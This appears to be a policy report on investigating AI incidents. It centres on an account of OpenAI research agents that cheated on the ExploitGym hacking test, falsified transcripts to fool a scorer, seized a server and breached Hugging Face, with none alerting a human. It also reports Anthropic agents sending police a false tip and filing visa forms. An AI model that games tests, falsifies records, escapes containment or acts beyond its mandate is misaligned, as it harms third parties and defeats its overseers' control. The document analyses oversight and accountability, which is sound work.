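Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face, the victim, investigated the breach by reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded events. It concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but it could not tell which model was behind them. According to the newsletter essay *The Agents are Escaping*, Hugging Face defended itself using GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, apparently because the safety restrictions on an American company's model hindered that work.

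OpenAI's own investigation was the broadest, covering its servers, training runs and missed warnings. OpenAI hired outside lawyers, and the security company CrowdStrike assisted them and helped validate the main findings. Work done for lawyers can be privileged under American law, so the public may never see what CrowdStrike wrote. In an NTSB investigation, the board would have decided whether CrowdStrike's work was relevant.

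OpenAI published embarrassing facts about itself, including the June 27 advice to let the test continue, but its report focuses on technical lessons. A separate review of how the company responds when models misbehave in training and testing was still under way in August.

The outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days.

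### The terms of the outside investigation

On July 29 the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) list in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The questions were which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of ExploitGym contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions METR had proposed the day before in a post about how to investigate such incidents.

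The agreement left out three topics in METR's post: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

OpenAI also set the formal period of the investigation, which ran from June 26, when agents first gained administrator control of Artifactory, to July 13, the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. But almost all the evidence came from July 7 to July 13. The researchers saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the server on July 6, and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

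They had planned a single two-day visit but ended up making three visits. On the first, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then about 200 more. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the material was. On the second visit, in early August, they picked messages from the board at random and tried to find the agents that had written them. The test suggested that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample, estimated the share at roughly 30 percent, and invited them back.

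On August 15 and 16 they received a much fuller set, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. That brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They estimated that these captured a little over 90 percent of the board's activity that week.

The investigators could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the simplest kind of experiment, changing one condition to see whether the model behaves differently. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

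METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of the company's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the researchers' private report to the company, and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from cuts they point out in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, but their statement is some evidence because they had seen what OpenAI removed.

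### What the agents did

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart. About 1,200 of them found the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

Most of the activity began with tasks that had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of cases the assigned flaw cannot be used to break into the target program. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

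Within hours the agents had a general method of producing the right answers by cheating. They held back from submitting them because ExploitGym's published paper had led them to expect an automated scorer that would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Agents spent days trying to disguise their cheating, although OpenAI's version of the test did not check for it. They attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. An AI classifier found some interest in the scorer in 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

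In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. The researchers found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

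This reasoning is better evidence than the coding agent's explanation in the PocketOS case, because the model produced it while acting. It may still leave out what drove the behaviour.

### Falsified transcripts

Investigators of AI misconduct rely on transcripts much as air accident investigators rely on flight recorders. In this case, agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, over 7 percent of the set.

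Every example Wijk and colleagues found was a small and fairly obvious test. The agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the scorer, with only rare, weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. Some agents also tried to remove earlier entries from their records, apparently without success. The researchers think the true share of falsified transcripts is somewhat higher than 7 percent, because their search missed cases they later found by other means. They could not rule out more skilful falsification, which by design would be harder to detect.

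The researchers learned only on their third visit that the falsification had succeeded. If the work had ended on July 31 as planned, their report would probably have treated the transcripts as reliable. The copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had regained administrator control of the server and could have altered or deleted messages. The researchers thought this unlikely because they had seen no successful deletion and the agents had little reason to attempt it, but they had no transcripts from those last days to check.

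A duty to preserve recordings after an accident, like the NTSB's, would not have been enough here, because the agents could change some of the evidence while OpenAI was still creating it. An investigator of AI incidents would also need records that agents cannot reach, or at least a second source to check the records against. The researchers had a second source for some of the evidence, since they could compare messages on the board with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

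### Using OpenAI's models to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), too much for the three researchers to read in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, then spot-checked the results. The model's cybersecurity restrictions hindered the analysis until OpenAI provided access without them. Hugging Face had apparently had a similar problem with an American model.

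The AI analysts produced more than a thousand pages, often hard to follow, and made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

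GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if it had. They expected its summaries to make the agents look either more innocent or more impressive than they were. Their counts of agents and messages are less exposed to this problem than their account of the agents' motives, which depends more on the model's judgement.

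A model from another company would have been a useful check. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong asked whether OpenAI's terms had ruled out using Anthropic's Claude or an openly available model, and one noted that the report does not make this clear. RAND had worried that overworked NTSB staff would rely too heavily on a manufacturer's engineers. The researchers investigating OpenAI depended on the company for the evidence, the people who could explain it, and the software used to analyze it.

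### Misbehaving models or management failures

METR and Redwood started from what the agents did and why. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that this is the wrong place to start, and warn that an investigation that begins with the model's behaviour may end up providing the company's defence. Drawing on their report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), they describe the breach as a case of "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held to account.

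The best evidence for their view comes from OpenAI. They count 64 days from the first sighting of the message board, on May 26, to July 29, when the company shut down the last active copy of the research model's family. During that time, staff let a test continue after an alert, and OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public models made attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times rarer.

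OpenAI ran those tests itself, after using hindsight to improve its monitors, so the tests may overstate what the monitoring would have achieved in July. Even a much weaker result would suggest that precautions the company already had could have made the breach far less likely.

Others had made similar arguments earlier. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said on a programme featured in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice could have prevented the breach. She also said that talk of autonomous models helps OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) thought the hype would steer regulators towards the wrong fixes.

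The CITP paper overstates some points. It attaches the figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the June 27 alert, but they describe the board that agents set up on July 8, after OpenAI had wiped the old one. The staff who let the June test continue may have been looking at something much smaller. The paper also criticises OpenAI for leaving its research models running until July 23, but doesn't mention that by July 20 OpenAI had stopped the ExploitGym tests and blocked new ones.

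The case for studying behaviour is that broken safeguards explain how the agents got out, but not what they did next. Most agents that had the chance to join an attack they recognised as out of bounds did so, and none told a human. A better sandbox would not remove that tendency, and the model would still have it in any other setting with weak controls. The problem also extends beyond one test at one company. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. A study of safeguards alone might well also have treated the transcripts as reliable.

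OpenAI has moved towards the behavioural explanation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the breach mainly as a security problem, and later as a result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The CITP paper raises concerns about this shift. But in its August post, OpenAI also blames missing safeguards and a weak response to early warnings, and says the breach should never have occurred, so it is not trying to blame everything on its models.

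The two explanations are connected because a model's tendencies come partly from its developer's training choices. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It later found that cheating by probing its systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training then rewarded such behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. Safety investigators would want to know who was monitoring those runs and why nobody stepped in.

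The outside researchers could not pursue that question because the agreement excluded both the origins of the behaviour and the effectiveness of the safeguards. Their report therefore covers the agents' conduct in detail but includes very little about the managers' conduct. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in May. This may be true, but the researchers had no mandate to check it. A similar limit on the NTSB's investigation of the Potomac collision would have allowed it to study the helicopter crew but not the FAA.

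The period OpenAI had set also left out an incident that occurred six days after it ended. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model used material left behind by the earlier attack to regain control of Artifactory, and then took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters. OpenAI says this model belonged to the same family as Astra, its next release, but had gone through different later training. An obvious question for an outsider was whether the dangerous tendencies extended to this close relative of a future product.

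### Investigators as guests

OpenAI's arrangement reversed the NTSB's party system, because the company under investigation admitted the investigators and its agreement with them defined what they could ask. Wijk and colleagues could request documents but, unlike the NTSB, could not subpoena them.

Even so, the researchers got far more data than OpenAI first offered. On August 3 they had proposed either a wider search for data or working with what they had, as long as they could describe its gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that a wider search would take substantial time. Nine days later, after reading a draft which said that most of the activity might be missing, it provided a fuller set. OpenAI had agreed from the start that the researchers could publish the broad scope and terms of their work. This gave them some leverage, because a report that listed serious gaps would have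 done less for OpenAI's credibility. That leverage is weak compared with a subpoena, and it works only on a company that cares what the report says.

They also worked quickly. The report appeared four weeks after the agreement, whereas the Potomac investigation, which was much broader, took a year.

Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They admit that these concerns affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators have less reason to weigh such concerns, because Boeing cannot refuse an investigation if one of its planes crashes.

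OpenAI sent the researchers comments and cuts on several drafts of their report, as parties comment on the NTSB's factual reports. It did not show them its own report before publication, though that report drew on their work. OpenAI also presented its version of events at the Black Hat security conference before the researchers' report came out, which an NTSB party could not have done without approval.

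Nobody with an opposing interest took part in the outside investigation. Under the NTSB's test, Hugging Face could probably have been a party, since agents used flaws in its systems, and so could JFrog, which makes Artifactory. ExploitGym's creators might have qualified too. Hugging Face's engineers would have had good reason to press for the logs of July 13 to 19 and to ask why OpenAI restarted its tests. The investigators used Hugging Face's published timeline for some technical details, but the only interviews they describe are with OpenAI's staff. Nguyen and colleagues point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees may hesitate to criticise management to investigators whom management invited.

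Wijk and colleagues called the arrangement an excellent precedent, and one LessWrong reader thought their report was much better than having only OpenAI's. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) found the limits of the investigation more frightening than its findings. Another LessWrong reader praised the researchers but said their report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite them again. This reader wanted a neutral investigator to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", by law if necessary.

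METR has called for more than it got at OpenAI. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, The Decoder reported.

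## Laws and proposals for investigating AI incidents

OpenAI could choose its outside investigators' questions because no public body was responsible for investigating. Three American states and the European Union require developers to report some AI incidents, and federal agencies have published voluntary advice on handling them, but none of these measures creates an independent investigator. Since the breach, researchers have proposed creating one, while members of Congress have introduced bills for auditors and review boards.

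### What the American states require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident", and all three define the term identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. One covers stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if someone dies or is injured as a result. Another covers loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. The third covers catastrophes, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage.

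The fourth category requires no injury. It covers incidents in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. The incident must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argued in July that the Hugging Face breach might meet some of these conditions but did not clearly meet all of them. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide it. The second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether a model would attack an outside company. The third was the hardest to judge, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, and almost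 any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to raise the risk of some distant catastrophe.

The outside investigators' report in August strengthened the case that the incident involved deception by showing that agents had disguised their cheating and falsified transcripts. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer that OpenAI was not using, so lawyers could dispute whether that subverted the company's monitoring. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

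Under this definition, a company may have to investigate an incident before it knows whether the incident must be reported. The company holds the transcripts, so it makes that judgement largely alone. In the garden-centre case, the developer would have nothing to report, because the agent injured nobody and did not deceive the developer. Even if the agent had altered its log to hide the stray password, someone would still have to argue that deleting 4,000 orders made a catastrophe more likely before the incident counted as reportable.

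Even when a company must report an incident, the report may contain little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list questions they would have wanted answered about the breach, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the company had seen similar behaviour before, how long it took to detect and stop the agents, and what it would change before restarting the tests. Several of these questions concern management's conduct, which OpenAI's agreement with its outside investigators largely excluded.

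The proposal would base the duty to report on how much the government or the public could learn about risk from an event. An unexpected event, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a failure of safety measures could each require a report, even if nobody was hurt. The duty would also cover models that companies use only internally, because these are often more capable than their public models and may run with fewer safeguards. A regulator would need the power to revise the categories as some kinds of event became familiar.

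A broad duty to report incidents could send officials too many minor reports and distract engineers during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by accepting a simple notice at first and a fuller account once the company has dealt with the problem. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, and combine and anonymise some of them. This seems workable, because a short report takes little time to write and officials could ask for more when one looked serious. But this requires staff who can recognise serious reports, and a state agency may not have them. Some state laws also restrict sharing what a state learns about companies' internal use of AI, so an office that can't interpret a report might be unable to pass it to someone who can.

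An organisation attacked by AI agents has clearer legal duties than the company that ran the agents. The law firm HSF Kramer advises in *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) that a hacked organisation has the same duties to notify people of a data breach whether the attacker was a person or an agent. The law is less settled on computer misuse offences and on who is responsible for an agent's acts.

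### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws because it requires some companies to investigate incidents as well as report them. Article 73 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. The company that supplies the system must tell the national authority about a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit falls to 10 days if someone has died and to two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The company must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem.

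The provider must tell the authority before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later search for causes. This rule resembles the American ban on moving aircraft wreckage. The rule protects the system better than it protects the surrounding evidence, such as the messages in which a manager switched off human approval for deletions.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models classed under the Act as having systemic risk, a group meant to include the most capable ones. Their providers must document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. As in the American states, the definition of a serious incident depends mostly on harm, though it also includes serious damage to property or the environment and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

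GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. But the EU does not require an independent investigation, so the authorities depend heavily on the company's account of its own conduct. The EU also does not require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

The Act also allows European authorities to share confidential information with other governments that have signed an agreement to protect it. Arnold and Llerena point out that the United States could use this to learn about incidents at American companies. This would be an indirect way to learn about a breach in which one American company's agents attacked another American company, but it may be quicker than waiting for Congress to act.

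### The federal guidance on control incidents

On October 16, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on protecting the sandboxes used in AI tests.

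The agencies use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI. They define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The definition does not require injury, financial loss or deception.

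It therefore covers much more than the state laws do. The message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, would probably have qualified. The garden-centre deletion would probably have qualified too. Nobody had told the agent to leave the password alone, but a limit can be implicit. NIST, NSA and CISA also define a near miss as an event that caused no control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

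If an attacker had hidden text in the garden centre's stock records telling any AI agent to delete the orders, the agencies would treat the deletion as instructed, and so not primarily as a control incident. This distinction is sensible when choosing a fix, but a company often cannot make it at the start, because investigators would first have to read what the agent had read. The duty to preserve evidence therefore needs to apply before anyone has classified the event.

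The document lists ten practices, from preparation to public reporting. The fifth is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and the seventh is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. The trouble that followed OpenAI's restart in July shows why containment should be checked first.

Some of the security advice could make evidence harder to keep. The agencies recommend single-use computing infrastructure where possible, so that agents cannot leave material behind for one another. They also recommend ways to terminate agents rapidly. Both should make an incident less likely to spread, but discarding a machine can destroy the record of what happened on it. A company that follows this advice would need to copy its records to a place the agents cannot reach before discarding a machine.

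*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the guidance is aimed especially at unreleased models and those running with reduced safeguards. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to work with independent auditors and evaluators, notify the government and share information publicly. But the guidance does not create an outside investigator, so the company runs the response and leads the search for causes. An honest company with good engineers could learn a lot this way, but one that doesn't want to find or disclose the causes can ignore the advice.

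The government is still working out who should do what. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. In November, the agency listed evidence collection, information sharing, and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). The division of responsibility matters most in a case like the garden centre's, where two companies each hold part of the evidence.

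### Anthropic's disclosures

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its Claude models took unsanctioned actions on government websites. In one, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Euronews' *Claude AI sent US police a false murder tip, authorities say* (2026) reported that the police criticised the company.

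Agents also filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reported that the applications were incomplete and that the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), the government had not processed any of the applications when the problem was discovered, and Anthropic has since revised its evaluation process.

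The public learned of the first visa application, made in May, about five months later, and of the August ones after five to ten weeks. Slow monitoring or slow disclosure could explain these delays. If Anthropic noticed the May application only after the August ones, a stricter reporting deadline would have changed little. If it noticed in May, an early warning to its own staff and other developers might have prevented the other 19. A reporting law could help distinguish the two failures by requiring companies to report when an event happened, when they detected it, and when they first told someone outside the company.

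American aviation rules require an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB of an accident immediately. Aircraft accidents are also much harder to miss than AI incidents. An agent that fills in a form on the wrong website causes no visible damage, and the website's owner may think the form is genuine. AI investigators will therefore rely more on developers' monitoring to detect incidents than the NTSB relies on airlines to detect crashes.

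Anthropic probably had no duty to report these events under the state laws, because nobody was injured and the false tip deceived the police rather than the developer. The federal definition of a control incident fits better, though an investigator would still have to examine the instructions. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes an AFP report that Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. A reasonable person would understand that list to rule out a false murder tip, but no single item clearly does. The model may have ignored a limit it could infer, the people who wrote the instructions may have failed to imagine this case, or both, as with the garden-centre agent.

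In response, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had created days earlier, told AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents immediately and to cooperate with law enforcement, Cross reported. The task force called this "not optional". Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, also described disclosure as a requirement. It is less clear how far this legally binds companies, because a task force normally needs a statute to impose a duty or a penalty. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may comply anyway. But cooperation with law enforcement is a poor basis for a safety investigation, since engineers who expect prosecutors to read their answers will be careful about what they say.

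### Investigators, regulators and testers

Nguyen and colleagues list official inquiries into OpenAI by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the individual attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Some of these bodies can compel evidence, unlike the researchers OpenAI invited. But attorneys general and the trade commission enforce the law, so they will mainly look for violations, and a Senate subcommittee has political aims as well as factual ones. None of them has the job of finding out why a model took an action nobody requested and then telling every other developer how to prevent it.

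Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has cited both the FAA and the NTSB as examples when discussing how to oversee AI. A government could create an AI version of just one of them, either a regulator that approves models before release or an investigator that examines what goes wrong afterwards.

OpenAI's written proposals give more attention to work done before an accident. The company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions for testing models before release, help for independent assessments, and legal requirements for developers and deployers to secure the systems they control. OpenAI also wants to use lessons from its own incidents to improve monitoring and incident response. These aims are useful, and better testing might have prevented the Hugging Face breach. But testers can look only for dangers somebody has thought of, and the breach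 itself began in a test.

### Proposals for an independent investigator

In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called for an agency to investigate AI incidents. After the breach, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal body modelled on the NTSB. Their September 2026 Guardian article, quoted at length in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, argues mainly that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct, and that the only outsiders who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

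The proposed agency could compel documents and testimony, and would have its own staff to examine the AI systems involved. It could also bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only on "clear triggers" and limit it to the incident that prompted it. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that companies did not face several investigations of the same event.

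The limits need careful drafting, because a trigger as narrow as the states' definition would have kept the agency out of the Hugging Face case. The NTSB avoids this problem by learning of far more accidents than it examines closely. An AI agency could likewise receive reports of many control incidents and near misses, then choose a few for full investigation.

Limiting the agency to the incident could also cause problems if a company's lawyers read that limit strictly. The NTSB's Potomac investigation covered years of decisions, and a comparable investigation of OpenAI would need the records of earlier training runs. The law could limit the agency to investigating the incident's causes, including those from before the week it happened.

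Giving one agency priority would spare engineers from explaining the same logs to seven offices. But a rule that covered only federal agencies, as the NTSB's does, would not stop the state attorneys general from continuing their own investigations. The NTSB also gives up its priority when officials suspect a crime. Officials will often suspect one when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, so an AI agency could lose its priority in the cases where it most needed it.

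The first two recommendations in GovAI's brief would require companies to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The third would build on this reporting by requiring independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases, which could include near misses.

Two other recommendations address practical problems in the Hugging Face case. One would require more reliable attribution, so that an agent could be traced to the company behind it. In July, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had carried out the attack, and at first neither did OpenAI. The other would specify what data developers must preserve. A company can meet a general duty to keep evidence by saving the final outputs while discarding the written reasoning or the permissions.

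The brief also suggests trial "safe harbours", which would give a company some legal protection if it reported early and candidly. This could help with events like the May visa application, which an outsider might never connect to a developer. But a company could also report quickly to escape the consequences of serious negligence. The NTSB offers less protection, since its rules keep the board's conclusions, but not the facts, out of damages suits. GovAI proposes a pilot rather than a permanent exemption, which is wise because nobody knows how much protection AI companies would need before they spoke freely.

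The final recommendation goes beyond the NTSB's powers. Developers would have to make plans to fix the failures investigators found, somebody would check that they had done so, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry. The investigators should probably not enforce the plans themselves, because developers would have more reason to treat them as opponents if they could order expensive changes.

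### Auditors and verification organisations

Members of the House have mostly proposed checks on models and ways to stop them. Days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, six members from both parties introduced a bill that would require developers to submit the most powerful models for independent security audits, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. Another bill, the Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt an AI model.

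The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require independent verification. Singh (2026) reports in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that OpenAI supports that provision, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access comparable to their employees'. Singh thinks the Hugging Face case should prompt lawmakers to decide what evaluators may investigate and what companies must do in response. In his view, calling the agents "rogue" treats their autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions in which they acted autonomously.

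When an incident happened, a verification organisation with employee-level access would already have read the company's safety plans and met its engineers, whereas METR and Redwood had six days on site. But the organisation should not lead the investigation of a model it had approved, because its own failure to spot the danger might be one of the causes, as the FAA's failures were in the Potomac collision. It could instead supply evidence, as the FAA does when it is a party to an NTSB investigation.

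Letting developers choose and pay their verifiers could create another conflict, because a verifier that embarrassed one client might lose others. METR's researchers felt a similar pressure at OpenAI even without payment. Government accreditation would set minimum standards of competence, but it would not remove that pressure.

The FRONTIER Act would also create a confidential channel for incident reports from developers and the public, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary. The act would override the three state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but leave general law and several other areas to the states. One national rule would be simpler for companies and could be broader than the states' definition. The commentary still calls it "a bold bet" to displace existing state laws when the federal version might not survive review.

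It also criticises the bill for leaving out whistleblower protections from an earlier proposal, which would have covered the whole industry and which employees could not have signed away. The omission matters for investigations as well as reporting, because an employee may be the only person able to tell investigators that a document like Boeing's fuel-tank study exists. A confidential channel helps that employee less if the company can work out who used it and dismiss them.

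### Review boards in Congress

A July 2026 bill (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. The bill covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Because this definition depends on what a model can do rather than whether it has hurt anyone, it could include unreleased models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

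NIST has the technical staff to support such a board, but it also co-wrote the federal guidance on AI incidents. If a company followed that guidance and its agents escaped anyway, a board inside NIST would have to consider whether NIST had given bad advice. Congress made the NTSB independent to avoid the same kind of conflict of interest. The conflict would grow if Congress also made the Commerce Department, which NIST is part of, responsible for accrediting the auditors.

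In November, lawmakers from both parties introduced the bill for a joint cyber and AI review board. DiMolfetta reported that they also proposed safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use, and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. A joint board makes more sense for cases like the Hugging Face breach, where investigators needed to understand both network security and model behaviour, than for cases like the false police tip, which involved no hacking.

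Creating the board by statute would make it harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board was. To avoid that board's other weaknesses, Congress would also have to give the new board staff, money and subpoena power, and keep companies' employees out of its deliberations.

It is uncertain whether any of these bills will pass. According to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026), House Democrats signalled at the start of December that they would investigate AI companies and push for new regulation after the agents' hacks, while Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws. Some people in both parties might support an investigator without power to regulate, since it would add no safety rules. But it would still cost money and give a new agency access to companies' most valuable secrets.

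### Where the party rules are missing

The three most developed proposals would do different work:

| | Arnold and Llerena's agency | GovAI's reforms | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Investigate serious incidents | Widen reporting and require investigation of serious cases | Verify developers' safety and collect incident reports |
| Access | Compelled documents and testimony | Mandatory reports and preserved data | Mandatory verification |
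| Expertise | Government staff, with outside groups such as METR | Investigators independent of the developer | Independent verification organisations |
| Confidentiality | Legal protection for some company information | Trial safe harbours for candid reports | Confidential reporting channel |
| Companies' role | Produce evidence | Report, preserve data and plan fixes | Submit to verification and report incidents |

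The first two come closest to the NTSB, but neither outline includes party rules. Arnold and Llerena borrow the board's subpoena power, its duty to preserve evidence and its use of outside experts, according to Common Dreams. They would also let investigators consult a company's employees, which is different from giving the company a supervised role in the fact-finding. GovAI's seven recommendations call for independent investigations but don't specify whether a developer's engineers could take part.

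An agency built on either outline would face these questions in its first case. If it had investigated the Hugging Face breach, it would have had to decide whether Hugging Face and the maker of the Artifactory server could join OpenAI in examining the logs. It would also have needed a rule on whether OpenAI could present its own account of the breach at a security conference before the investigation ended, and a penalty for withholding a transcript.

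The NTSB wrote most of its party rules itself, as regulations. Congress could likewise create an agency to investigate AI incidents, give it power over evidence, and let it write its own party rules. The agency could then change those rules after its first few investigations without going back to Congress. But developers would have to decide whether to support the bill before they knew what cooperation would require of them, and some might insist that the law itself include the protections.

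## Evidence and expertise in an AI investigation

After an air crash, investigators can lay out the wreckage in a hangar and read flight recorders that have logged thousands of measurements. In 2020 Winfield and colleagues proposed an equivalent for robots, an "ethical black box" to record a robot's sensor data and decisions. This suits a care robot, which is a single machine in one house, but an AI agent may run on a developer's servers, follow a deployer's instructions and act through a third company's website. Investigators would have to assemble the record from all three, and some of it may be kept for only 30 days.

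### What investigators would need to see

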